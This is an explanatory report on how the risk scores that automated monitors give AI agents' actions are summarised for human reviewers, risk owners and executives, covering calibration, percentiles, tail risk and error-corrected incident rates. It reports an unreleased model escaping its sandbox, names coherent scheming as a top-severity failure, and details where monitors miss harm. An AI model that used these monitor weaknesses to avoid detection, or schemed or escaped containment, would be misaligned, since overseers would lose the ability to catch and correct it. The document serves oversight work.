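# Summarising the risk of many AI agents' actions for human overseers

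## What is being summarised, and who reads the summary?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by doing things outside itself, such as running commands, editing files, calling other software and sending messages. Each of these steps is an action. All the actions an agent takes on one task, in sequence, make up a session, which research papers often call a trajectory. An organisation's fleet is all the agents it runs or answers for. A fleet can easily take more actions than its human overseers can review. For example, a thousand agents that each work through 25 sessions a day, at 40 actions a session, take a million actions a day.

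Organisations therefore use a monitor to do the first reading. A monitor is an automated system, often itself a language model, that reads an action or a session and gives it a number called the risk score. Depending on the monitor, the score may be a rank, a probability that something goes wrong, or an expected loss in money. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report with authors from industry, universities and civil society, describes the general arrangement, in which automated systems track agents as they work, flag anomalies, and either halt the agent or pass the case to a person.

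A million risk scores are no easier to read than a million actions, so someone has to summarise them. In most fleets, nearly all the scores will be tiny and nearly all the actions harmless, but a careless summary can hide the few dangerous ones.

### One action, from agent to summary

In an invented example, an agent at a payments company is asked to speed up a slow database, and its 23rd action is a command that deletes a table of old transactions. The monitor receives the command, the instructions, the agent's earlier steps and perhaps its written reasoning. It returns a score of 0.02, meaning a 2% chance of an incident. An incident is any event the company would count as harm, such as lost records or a payment to the wrong account.

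If the monitor scores the command before it runs, the system can hold the command until a person has looked at it. Once the command has run, the table is already gone, and a high score can only start an investigation.

Either way, software combines the 0.02 with the session's other 39 scores into a figure for the session, then the day's sessions into a figure for the agent, and the agents' figures into one for the fleet. With the thousand agents above, a million action scores become 25,000 session scores, then 1,000 agent scores, then perhaps one number on a slide. Someone has to choose a rule for each step, such as keeping the highest score, adding the scores up, averaging them, or counting how many exceed a threshold. Whether the deleted table is still visible in the fleet's figure, or is already lost in the session's, depends on the rule.

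OpenAI runs a pipeline of this kind on the coding agents its staff use. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor in March 2026 was a language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. It read each completed session, including the agent's reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs. Within 30 minutes it assigned a category and a severity level, and it alerted human teams to suspicious cases. The risk score was therefore a grade for a whole session rather than a probability.

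By then OpenAI had run the system for five months and monitored tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 of them triggered moderate-severity alerts. No real session reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming, where an agent follows a hidden plan of its own.

OpenAI could not have reviewed every session by hand. If there were 20 million sessions and a person needed five minutes for each, the work would have taken about 1,400 people reading eight hours a day, every day, for the whole five months. The 1,000 moderate alerts come to about seven a day, which a small team can manage.

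The zero at the top level covers only real sessions, whereas many of the 1,000 moderate alerts came from red-teaming, in which staff deliberately provoke bad behaviour to test the defences. The number of genuine moderate cases is therefore well below 1,000. Less than 0.1% of traffic ran in bespoke or local set-ups that the monitor did not cover. If traffic means sessions, that could be up to 20,000 of the 20 million, or twenty times the number of moderate alerts.

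OpenAI also acknowledged that it could not yet measure with confidence how much the monitor missed, in ordinary use, among the sessions it did read. It reported that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, as well as others that nobody had reported. This is only somewhat reassuring, since employees can report only what they notice.

The pipeline has since grown longer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four automated layers before the human response: activation probes (small detectors that read signals inside the model), a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, and an automated investigation. A person at the end of such a pipeline depends on several rounds of machine judgement about what deserves attention.

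### Three overseers and their decisions

An overseer is a person who can act on the summary. Overseers need different information depending on what actions they can take, so a summary that suits one may be useless to another.

A reviewer decides whether to stop or allow a single action. The reviewer at the payments company needs to see the deletion command, the steps that led to it and the reason for the alert. The fleet's average score does not help with this decision. Reviewers decide within minutes and work through a queue, so the length of the queue also matters. When people face many alerts, most of them unimportant, they become less attentive and less accurate, an effect known as alert fatigue.

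In OpenAI's March arrangement, the reviewer could investigate and repair but not stop or allow an action, because the session was over before the monitor read it. OpenAI said that faster monitoring could eventually allow checks before an action takes place. How much the delay matters depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Partnership on AI classes financial transactions, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and work inside a test environment as reversible. A half-hour delay matters little when an agent has broken a test copy of some code, but by then it may be too late to reverse a payment.

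A risk owner is the person accountable for a deployment, meaning a particular set of agents doing a particular kind of work. The risk owner decides whether to change a permission or pause the deployment, and patterns across cases matter more to that decision than single cases. If 60 alerts in a week trace back to the same permission to delete tables, the sensible response is to withdraw it, but a reviewer who clears the alerts one at a time may never notice that they have the same cause. The risk owner needs scores broken down by agent, tool and type of task, alongside last month's figures.

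OpenAI faced a decision of this sort in the summer of 2026. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the company's limited internal use of a model it had trained for long-running tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access to the model and then built new tests from the failures. A table that only counts alerts under existing headings might not have been enough to prompt the pause, because a new kind of failure may have no heading yet or may go unnoticed under an old one.

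Executives and board members decide whether to fund, expand or halt the use of agents. They seldom look at individual cases and may read only one page a month on the subject. That page has to convey how severe a plausible bad outcome would be, whether the oversight is working, and what the oversight costs.

All of these came up at OpenAI in August 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused training of its most advanced models and moved resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. The newsletter thezvi quotes Heath as also reporting that training of the forthcoming model Astra had stopped for two weeks, that a larger run remained on hold, and that the chief executive, Sam Altman, said much computing power had gone to "these new monitoring systems" as well as to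 alignment research.

Constantin (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. Partnership on AI had warned that monitoring could cost about as much as running the agents. The reported overhead is much lower, but somebody senior still has to approve it and will want to know what they get for it. Constantin also reported that Anthropic saw no need to pause, so leaders of competing companies can reach opposite decisions in the same month.

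As of March, the same company's monitor had recorded no real session at the highest severity. That count covered only past sessions, and an executive who used it as a forecast would have planned badly for the summer.

In a small firm, one person may hold two or all of these jobs. Larger organisations increasingly have official guidance on how to divide them. In January 2026, Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI) launched a framework for organisations that deploy agents, which its *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents as the first comprehensive guide of its kind. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* lists the framework's four steps: assess the risks and limit the agents' powers, make humans accountable at critical points, apply technical controls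 throughout an agent's life, and train and inform end users. Limiting an agent's powers is the risk owner's job. Reviewers who are accountable at critical points need the authority to refuse an action and enough time to examine it.

### Describing a large set of scores

Almost every summary of a fleet relies on a few statistical terms, and an example with ten scores is enough to explain them. Suppose a session has ten actions, and the monitor gives them these probabilities of an incident, from lowest to highest: 1%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 3%, 5% and 80%.

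The distribution of the scores shows how often each value occurs. Here, three actions scored 1%, three scored 2%, two scored 3%, one scored 5% and one scored 80%. The distribution leaves out only which action received which score. Every other figure in a summary condenses the distribution.

The mean, or ordinary average, is the sum of the scores divided by the number of scores. These ten scores add up to 100%, so their mean is 10%. No action scored close to 10%; nine scored lower and one scored much higher.

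A percentile is the value that a given share of the scores does not exceed. Nine of the ten scores are 5% or lower, so the 90th percentile is 5%. The 50th percentile, or median, is 2%. For large fleets, people tend to quote high percentiles such as the 99.9th. On a day with a million actions, up to 1,000 scores can lie above the 99.9th percentile.

The tail of a distribution is its far end, where values are extreme and few. In the ten scores, the tail is the single 80%. A tail has no natural starting point, so anyone who reports on it has to choose a cut-off, such as the worst 1% or the worst 0.1%.

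### Two things called "the tail"

People who work on risk use the word in two ways, and a summary that mixes the two can rank the most dangerous action last.

"Tail" can mean the actions with the highest scores, which a reviewer sees first after sorting the day's actions from highest to lowest. It can also mean outcomes that are improbable but very harmful. Insurers and banks usually use "tail risk" in this second sense, for the part of the total expected harm that comes from such outcomes.

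Ranking actions by their probability of causing a loss can give a different order from ranking them by expected loss, which is that probability multiplied by the size of the loss. For example, if one action has a 30% chance of losing $100 and another has a 1-in-100,000 chance of losing $50 million, the expected loss is $30 for the first and $500 for the second. When the score is a probability, the second action scores 0.00001 against 0.3 for the first, so a reviewer would have no reason to open it, even though its expected loss is more than sixteen times as large.

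Agents in a fleet also repeat the same kinds of action. If they take the second kind 1,000 times a day, the organisation should expect a $50 million loss about once every hundred days, even though each action's score is too low to attract attention.

Scoring actions by expected loss fixes the ranking but hides how large a loss could be. An action that is certain to lose $500 has the same expected loss as the action that might lose $50 million. A company can absorb many $500 losses as a running cost, but one $50 million loss could close it. An executive therefore needs to know both the expected loss and the size of the possible loss, so one number per action is not enough.

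Estimating the size of a loss is separate from estimating its probability, and in some ways easier. Partnership on AI proposes judging agents by the stakes of their actions, by reversibility, and by affordances, meaning what the agent's design enables it to do. It counts access to sensitive personal and financial data and the power to alter critical code as high-stakes, and scheduling and summarising text as low-stakes. An organisation can assess much of this from the agent's permissions before the agent acts. For example, an agent that cannot move money cannot make a $50 million transfer, so the risk owner has some control over large losses even where the monitor's probability estimates are poor.

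### Two invented days

We can compare different summaries on the same data by using two invented days. On each day, a fleet takes 1,000,000 actions, and the monitor scores each action with the probability that it causes an incident. We assume for now that the scores are well calibrated, so about one in five actions with a score of 0.2 causes an incident. The example doesn't include the severity of incidents, so it concerns the tail of high scores, not the tail of severe outcomes.

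| Day | Number of actions | Score of each action | The same score in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day A | 999,990 | 0.0000001 | 1 in 10 million |
| Day A | 10 | 0.2 | 1 in 5 |
| Day B | 1,000,000 | 0.0000021 | about 1 in 476,000 |

On Day A, almost every action is practically harmless, but ten actions each have about a one in five chance of causing an incident. Those ten might all belong to one session or to ten different agents. On Day B, each action is 21 times as risky as an ordinary action on Day A, though still very safe on its own. A reviewer looking for the riskiest action on Day B would find a million equally risky ones.

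## What does a risk score mean, and can it be read as a probability?

On Day A, ten actions with a score of 0.2 added up to about two expected incidents. That sum is valid only if the scores are probabilities and those probabilities match how often incidents happen. Few monitors come with evidence of either. Some return a level such as "high", and others return a number from 1 to 10. In the studies published so far, monitors that return probabilities tend to give values too close to 0 or 1.

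### Levels, probabilities and expected losses

An ordinal score only ranks cases. For example, "high" is worse than "medium", but nobody has defined how much worse. The severity levels of OpenAI's monitor are ordinal. The scores from 1 to 10 that people ask language models for, such as those Anthropic has used for agents' actions, are usually ordinal too, because an 8 need not be twice as risky as a 4.

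People can sort ordinal scores, pick out the highest, count how many reach a given level and report a percentile. Adding or averaging them requires an extra assumption about the size of the gaps between levels. The psychologist S. S. Stevens, who set out the theory of measurement scales in 1946, thought it "of questionable propriety" to compute a mean from rank order alone, as *S. S. Stevens Revisited* quotes him. A blog post on statistics, *Ordinal data* (2025), illustrates the problem: everyone would rank a death above a heart attack, but how many heart attacks would be as bad as one death? Anyone who averages levels assumes an answer to a question like this, usually without noticing.

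What a risk score means can determine which agent looks worse. Sematext's *Risk Scores & Priorities* describes a monitoring product in which the customer gives each alert rule a priority. The software converts that priority to a score of 0 for info, 10 for medium, 20 for high or 30 for critical. Suppose agent X sets off two info alerts and one critical alert, while agent Y sets off two medium alerts and one high alert.

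| Numbers for info, medium, high, critical | Average for agent X | Average for agent Y | Agent that looks worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 10, 20, 30 | 10 | 13.3 | Y |
| 0, 10, 20, 100 | 33.3 | 13.3 | X |

Both numberings keep the priorities in the same order, and the agents did the same things in both rows. Sematext's product combines its event scores into a session score from 0 to 100 instead of averaging them, and each further risky event adds less as the total nears 100. The session score still depends on the spacing of 10, 20 and 30, which someone chose. It also looks like a percentage, but a score of 80 does not mean an 80% chance of harm.

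Probabilities allow more arithmetic than risk levels do. Adding them across actions gives the expected number of incidents, even when incidents tend to happen together, and averaging them gives the expected incident rate. Expected losses in money can also be added, so a risk owner can compare the total with the cost of reviewing more actions. But to estimate expected losses, the monitor has to get both the frequency and the size of losses right, whereas levels only have to rank actions correctly.

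Many organisations combine ordinal levels of frequency and severity in a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority to each combination. In a mathematical analysis of these tables, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating.

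A risk matrix can give a lower rating to an action with a larger expected loss. Suppose a matrix counts a chance of at least 10% as "likely" and a loss of at least $1 million as "severe". It rates an action high if it is both, medium if it is one of them and low if it is neither. An action with a 9% chance of losing $900,000 is then rated low, although its expected loss is $81,000. An action with a 10% chance of losing $1,000 is rated medium, although its expected loss is only $100.

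Cox found that a risk matrix can be "worse than useless" when the frequency and severity of hazards are negatively correlated, because it can lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. A fleet of agents plausibly fits that description, with many small slips and a few possible disasters. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) builds on Cox's work to argue for numerical ranges and probability distributions instead. These rank risks better only if the probabilities are roughly right.

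### Calibration is different from ranking

A monitor is calibrated if its scores match how often actions turn out to be harmful. For example, about 10% of the actions it scores at 10% should turn out harmful. Checking this requires knowing the outcomes of a set of scored actions. The results are usually plotted in a reliability diagram. The analyst groups the actions into bins by score and plots one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful actions on the vertical axis. A calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean that the scores are too high.

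Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = sum over all bins of (share of actions in the bin) × |average score in the bin − share harmful in the bin|

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared gap between score and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a harmful action and 0 for a harmless one:

Brier score = average of (score − outcome)²

Lower values are better for both. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a monitor minimises its expected penalty by returning the true probability. If an action's true chance of harm is q and the monitor returns p, the expected penalty is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the penalty is lowest only when p equals q.

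Since ECE weights each bin by the number of actions in it, a fleet's ECE depends almost entirely on harmless actions with very low scores. Suppose a monitor scores 999,000 actions at 0.01%, and 0.01% of them, or about 100, are harmful. It scores the other 1,000 actions at 90%, but only 10% of them, or 100, are harmful. The ECE is 0.001 × 0.8, or 0.08%, which looks very good. But the scores add up to about 1,000 expected incidents, when there are only about 200, and all of the error is in the high-scoring actions that reviewers open first.

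A second monitor might give every action the same score of 0.02%. Its ECE would be zero, because 200 of the million actions, or 0.02%, are harmful. Its Brier score would also be better, at about 0.0002 compared with the first monitor's 0.0008. A reviewer would still much prefer the first monitor, because half of the harmful actions are in the group of 1,000 it picked out, and identical scores don't help the reviewer decide which actions to check.

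The first monitor has some ability to rank actions by risk. The standard measure of this ability is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful action gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. The first monitor's AUROC is about 0.75 and the second's is exactly 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a monitor can have an excellent AUROC even if its scores are meaningless as probabilities.

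A reviewer who works down a sorted queue depends on the ranking, while anyone who adds scores up, including an executive who reads the total, depends on calibration. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable queue, because AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would flag far too many actions. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of how to turn monitor scores into alarms, cites an earlier system as evidence that strong ranking need not give usable first alerts at low false alarm rates.

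### Evidence from safety classifiers

Most of the evidence on calibration comes from guard models, which judge text as safe or unsafe, rather than from monitors of agents' actions. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) reports the broadest comparison. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half harmful and half benign, asked six general-purpose language models whether to flag each one, and tested four guard models on the same items. The paper's expected calibration error (ECE) compares a model's confidence in its verdict with how often the verdict is right.

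Among the six general-purpose models, ECE ranged from 0.126 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.368 for Llama-3.1-8B, and all six were overconfident. Hu left Qwen2.5-32B out of his main ranking, where OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 0.127. The overall ECE hid large differences between harmful and benign items. Llama's ECE was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on benign ones, because it flagged 85% of the benign items, and did so with high confidence. OLMo's was 0.310 on harmful items and 0.063 on benign ones. A buyer choosing from the main ranking on ECE alone would have picked OLMo, even though it missed 54% of the harmful content, more than any of the others.

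On benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, the guard models were better calibrated, with an average expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.13, against 0.205 for the general-purpose models. They also raised fewer false alarms, but two of them missed many harmful items. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%.

Hu then tried the standard fix, temperature scaling, which converts each probability to log-odds, divides by a constant called the temperature, and converts back. A temperature above 1 pulls every score towards 50%. The fitted temperature for Llama was 9.0, which turns a score of 99% into about 62%. Fitting one temperature per model cut the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The scaling did not change any verdicts or the order of the items, so it did not help a reviewer working through a queue.

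These are small models, and newer ones may do better. The larger obstacle to using such results in a fleet is that half of Hu's items were harmful. On a balanced set, a calibrated score of 90% means that harmful items receive that score nine times as often as harmless ones. Suppose one in 1,000 of the fleet's actions is harmful, and the monitor scores harmful and harmless actions just as it did in the test. For every nine harmful actions with that score there will be 999 harmless ones, so the true probability of harm is about 0.9%. To correct for this, the analyst has to subtract a constant from the log-odds, here about 6.9. Temperature scaling can't do this, because it only stretches or shrinks scores around 50%.

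In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured errors that ECE can hide. Their metric, the overconfident error rate, is the share of all items that a guard model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. They also built LLaDA-Guard, which, unlike most guards, masks parts of a text, tries to reconstruct them once under the label "safe" and once under "unsafe", and compares how well each label predicts the original words.

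Across held-out benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard's average ECE was 0.0875, against 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, and its overconfident error rate was also low. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking unsafe items but made substantially more mistakes with high confidence, so a real guard model can rank well and still be poorly calibrated. LLaDA-Guard's probabilities are also based on the assumption that safe and unsafe texts are equally common, so they would need the same correction for the base rate.

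In *ProbGuard*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a guard to produce a probability from the start. The guard reads the first few steps of a model's answer, including the probabilities of words the model might have chosen, and estimates the chance that the finished answer will be unsafe. To create the training targets, they let the model finish each opening 16 times and had another model judge whether each result was safe. If 4 of the 16 were unsafe, the target was 25%.

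In tests on three language models with three datasets each, ProbGuard was the best calibrated in all nine combinations. On average, its Brier score was 79.6% lower and its expected calibration error (ECE) 71.9% lower than those of the best of 13 alternatives. The comparison somewhat favours ProbGuard, because most of the alternatives were built to classify a text, not to forecast how an unfinished answer would end. ProbGuard's targets also came from a judge model, so its probabilities are calibrated to that model's judgements, including any mistakes. The method could still suit agents, because the safety of many actions depends on the next few steps.

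There is less evidence on agents. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) tested three ways of getting an agent to state its confidence. With all three, the agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate. The scores were useful for ranking but needed recalibration before anyone could read them as probabilities.

### Scores that pile up at the ends of the scale

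Calibration and ranking both suffer when a monitor uses only a few values. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested monitors that score an agent's conversation from 1 to 10. They wanted each monitor to flag fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. Some monitors could not do this at any threshold, because they gave the maximum score to more than 10% of harmless conversations, and even the highest threshold flags all of those. Pramod and colleagues call the lowest false alarm rate a monitor can reach its saturation floor.

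The lowest possible false alarm rate can be very high. One monitor, which read the whole conversation and judged what the tasks would achieve together, worked well when users had split a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces. But on prompt injection, where a malicious instruction arrives inside something the agent reads, such as an email, its lowest possible rate was 63%. Another monitor's was 86%. Both were also barely better than chance at ranking injection cases, so tied scores were only part of the problem.

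Tied scores can also make a monitor much less useful, even if it distinguishes harmful items from harmless ones quite well. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a guard that reasons in writing before its verdict with one that returns only a label. The reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1. When the false alarm rate had to stay at 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall, the share of harmful items it catches. The label-only guard had smoother scores and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.3%, which rescaling with a single temperature parameter reduced to 1.5%.

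*Iris Content Guard* (2026) also found that the scores of reasoning models tend to sit close to 0 or 1. It kept items with tied scores together when setting thresholds, which is the fair way to compare such models. Its guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests while flagging at most 5% of safe ones. But if a fleet of agents took a million harmless actions a day, a 5% false alarm rate would mean 50,000 false alarms daily.

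At that scale, even a floor of 0.1% puts 1,000 harmless actions at the top score, alongside any harmful ones. If the reviewers can open 100 cases, they have to choose among the tied actions at random and will see fewer than one in ten of the harmful ones. An organisation can break some ties by asking the monitor several times and averaging the answers, as Pramod and colleagues did with five samples for most of their models, but actions that get a 10 every time will remain tied.

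A limit at the bottom of the scale distorts totals more. If a monitor never gives a score below 1%, its scores for a million harmless actions add up to at least 10,000 expected incidents, when the true number is zero. On Day A, the ten dangerous actions would contribute 2 to a total of about 10,002, so removing them would barely change it. Dividing a 1-to-10 score by ten is worse, because the lowest possible score becomes 10% and the total at least 100,000. A language model that answers in whole percentages can go below 1% only by answering 0%, which rules out an incident altogether.

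No one can confirm a score as small as Day A's 1 in 10 million by looking at individual actions. Under the statistical rule of three, if a sample of n cases contains no incidents, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Showing that a rate is below 1 in 10 million would therefore take 30 million actions without an incident. An organisation can instead check whether the number of incidents in a large group of low-scored actions roughly matches the sum of their scores.

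### Correcting a fleet's rate with labelled actions

An organisation that cannot trust the scores as probabilities can instead use the monitor as a yes-or-no detector and adjust the count of flagged actions to account for the monitor's errors. People label a sample of actions as harmful or harmless, and the organisation uses the sample to estimate the monitor's sensitivity (the share of harmful actions it flags) and specificity (the share of harmless actions it does not flag, or 1 minus the false alarm rate).

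Flags come from two places. The monitor rightly flags some harmful actions and wrongly flags some harmless ones, so:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Epidemiologists call this correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for disease surveys. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers. In the paper's simulations, the raw rate was biased at nearly every true rate tested, while the corrected rate stayed close to the true one.

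Harm in a fleet is much rarer than the errors in those simulations, which makes the formula fragile. Suppose the monitor flags 5,000 of a million actions (0.5%) and has a sensitivity of 80%.

| Specificity | Corrected rate of harmful actions | Harmful actions in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 99.7% | 0.25% | about 2,500 |
| 99.6% | 0.13% | about 1,260 |
| 99.5% | 0% | 0 |
| 99.4% | −0.13% | impossible |

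At a specificity of 99.5%, false alarms account for all 5,000 flags, which implies no harmful actions. If specificity were a tenth of a percentage point higher, the same number of flags would imply more than a thousand harmful actions. Few organisations could measure a difference that small.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that when 0.1% of content breaks the rules, a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used a language model to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, concludes that when prevalence is about one in a thousand, the count corrected for the model's errors is meaningless unless the false alarm rate is close to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the false alarm rate for one film catalogue was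 estimated from three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

More labels help, but slowly. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [f(1 − f)/n + (1 − t)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + t² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here f is the flagged rate among n actions, t is the true rate, s is sensitivity, c is specificity, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of labelled harmless and harmful actions. With a million actions the first term is close to zero, so the labelled sample determines the precision. In the row with 99.6% specificity, if people have labelled 2,000 harmless actions, the middle term alone gives a standard error of about 0.18 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.13% being estimated. Reducing that error to 0.03 points would take about 70,000 labelled harmless actions.

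Lee and colleagues also asked when it is better to ignore the judge and count the harmful cases in a random labelled sample. By their formula, the direct count is much better here, with about a fifth of the variance for the same number of random labels. On real data, none of the seven language-model judges they assessed this way beat human labels alone on Chatbot Arena, a benchmark of people's preferences between chatbot answers, although one did on an easier benchmark.

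The monitor is more useful for deciding which actions to label. With 99.6% specificity, about 1,000 of the 5,000 flagged actions are harmful. If people label a random 500 of the flagged actions, they will find about 100 harmful ones and can estimate that roughly 830 to 1,180 of all the flagged actions are harmful. A small team can do this in a day or two without estimating the monitor's specificity.

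Estimating the number of missed harmful actions takes the most review. About 250 harmful actions are among the 995,000 that the monitor did not flag, or one in 4,000. A random sample of 2,000 of these would most likely contain none, and by the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the number missed would then still be almost 1,500. An organisation can get a better estimate by sampling more heavily where the scores are less certain. *Counting the Uncounted* took extra cases from the middle of the model's probability range and random ones from each end, then weighted them to correct for the uneven sampling. Even so, a report can state the number of detected harmful actions with far more confidence than the number of missed ones.

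Sometimes a flagged rate contains no information. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check flagged none of 100 conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects in them. When nothing is flagged, the formula gives zero or less, whatever the sensitivity.

Zhang and colleagues traced the failure to the way the company had connected its software. The language-model judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation, so it filed 113 of 114 notes about order confirmations and shopping carts under brand voice. The final check did not use those scores, and failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no answer or broke a fixed rule. The study covers one product, but anyone who reads a zero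 on a dashboard should first find out what could have raised the score.

Human labels also contain errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) explains that people miss more positive cases when such cases are rare. Labellers who see the same low base rate tend to make the same mistakes, so adding more labellers may not help. Seeing the machine's verdict can also sway labellers towards it. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form displayed the judge's verdict, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect. It is safer to hide the monitor's score from the people who check it.

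### When the agents or the monitor change

A correction may become wrong over time. But the Rogan-Gladen formula still holds if only the base rate changes, for example when the fleet takes on riskier work, because sensitivity and specificity describe how the monitor treats each kind of action separately. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. A popular alternative takes the average difference between human labels and monitor flags in the labelled sample and adds it to the fleet's flagged rate. That method became biased when the base rate in the labelled sample differed from the base rate in the data being corrected.

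A model update can change the monitor's sensitivity and specificity, even when the organisation replaces only the agents and leaves the monitor alone. A new agent may make subtler mistakes, or explain them more persuasively.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured this kind of change. Two language-model judges marked answers to exam questions from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The paper scores each judge by sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction formula, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that does no better than guessing. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, and the other scored 0.53 and 0.18. The gaps were much smaller on mathematics questions.

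Dividing by a small number magnifies any error in the correction. When Fiedler reused one model's sensitivity and specificity to correct the other's results, one comparison favoured the wrong model with high confidence. In his simulations, a large enough mismatch between the two models' rates made the corrected comparison worse than the raw one. The method that adds the average difference did better because he gave it fresh labels for each model. So an organisation can keep using its old error rates if only the agents' work changes, but it needs new labels after a model update. Otherwise, the reported incident rate may fall only because the monitor is worse at recognising the new model's mistakes.

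*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses looser knowledge, estimating the failure rate from limits on how bad the judge can be. Planted test cases are another quick source of evidence. OpenAI's red-teaming already produces sessions that staff know are bad, and the share that the monitor flags estimates its sensitivity, though only for the kinds of failure that staff thought to provoke.

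If the scores are probabilities, recalibrating them may need few labels. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) introduces CalibFormer, a small model that compares a language model's predictions on a few labelled examples in the prompt with the correct answers, then adjusts the language model's confidence on the next case. On models and tasks not seen in training, CalibFormer cut the average expected calibration error (ECE) by 41% to 73%. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE fell from 12.2% to 4.5%.

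Labelled examples in a monitor's prompt could provide a similar adjustment on the day of an update. But CalibFormer was trained on prompts with 20 examples each, and 20 examples can reveal only a general tendency to overconfidence. They are too few to show whether actions scored at 1 in 10,000 actually cause incidents at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a difference that would multiply a fleet's expected incidents by ten.

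## What do averages, totals and percentiles show, and what do they hide?

Two invented days, Day A and Day B, each have a million calibrated scores. On Day A, ten actions score 0.2 and the rest score 0.0000001. On Day B, every action scores 0.0000021. Common summaries give conflicting impressions of the two days.

| Summary | Day A | Day B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.0000021 | 0.0000021 |
| Expected incidents (sum of scores) | 2.1 | 2.1 |
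| Median score | 0.0000001 | 0.0000021 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.0000001 | 0.0000021 |
| Share of expected incidents from the ten highest-scoring actions | 95% | 0.001% |

The mean and total risk are the same on both days, but the 99.9th percentile is 21 times higher on Day B. A risk owner who assigned reviewers by that percentile would send them to Day B, even though they can prevent far more harm on Day A. Stopping the ten riskiest actions on Day A lowers expected incidents from 2.1 to 0.1, while stopping any ten actions on Day B lowers them by only about 0.00002.

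Real agents can produce either pattern. Agents choose their words partly at random, so the same instructions can lead to different actions on different days. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026), which proposes a way to measure how safe an agent is in use, explains that training models to refuse makes unsafe behaviour improbable but still possible. Before the agents start work, a fleet therefore looks like Day B, with a small chance of trouble in every session. Once they have acted, the scores look like Day A if the monitor can pick out the few sessions that went wrong, but still look like Day B if it gives every action the same score.

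### What the total gets right

Because the scores are calibrated probabilities, the expected number of incidents is 2.1 on both days. If every incident costs $10,000 and nobody intervenes, the company should expect to lose $21,000 on either day. If the actions are also independent, the chance of no incidents is similar, at about 10% on Day A and 12% on Day B. An executive who only needs to set aside money for incidents can use the total and ignore how the scores are distributed.

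The total does not show whether incidents will happen together. Suppose Day A's ten dangerous actions all depend on the same backup, which has a 20% chance of being faulty. There is then an 80% chance that none of the ten causes an incident and a 20% chance that all ten do. The expected number of incidents from those actions is still two, but ten at once may be much harder to handle than two.

A count of incidents is also a poor guide when some incidents are much worse than others. This was the case in commercial aviation in 2025, according to *Our latest Safety Report spotlights aviation's progress and its most urgent challenge* from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport.

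| | 2024 | 2025 |
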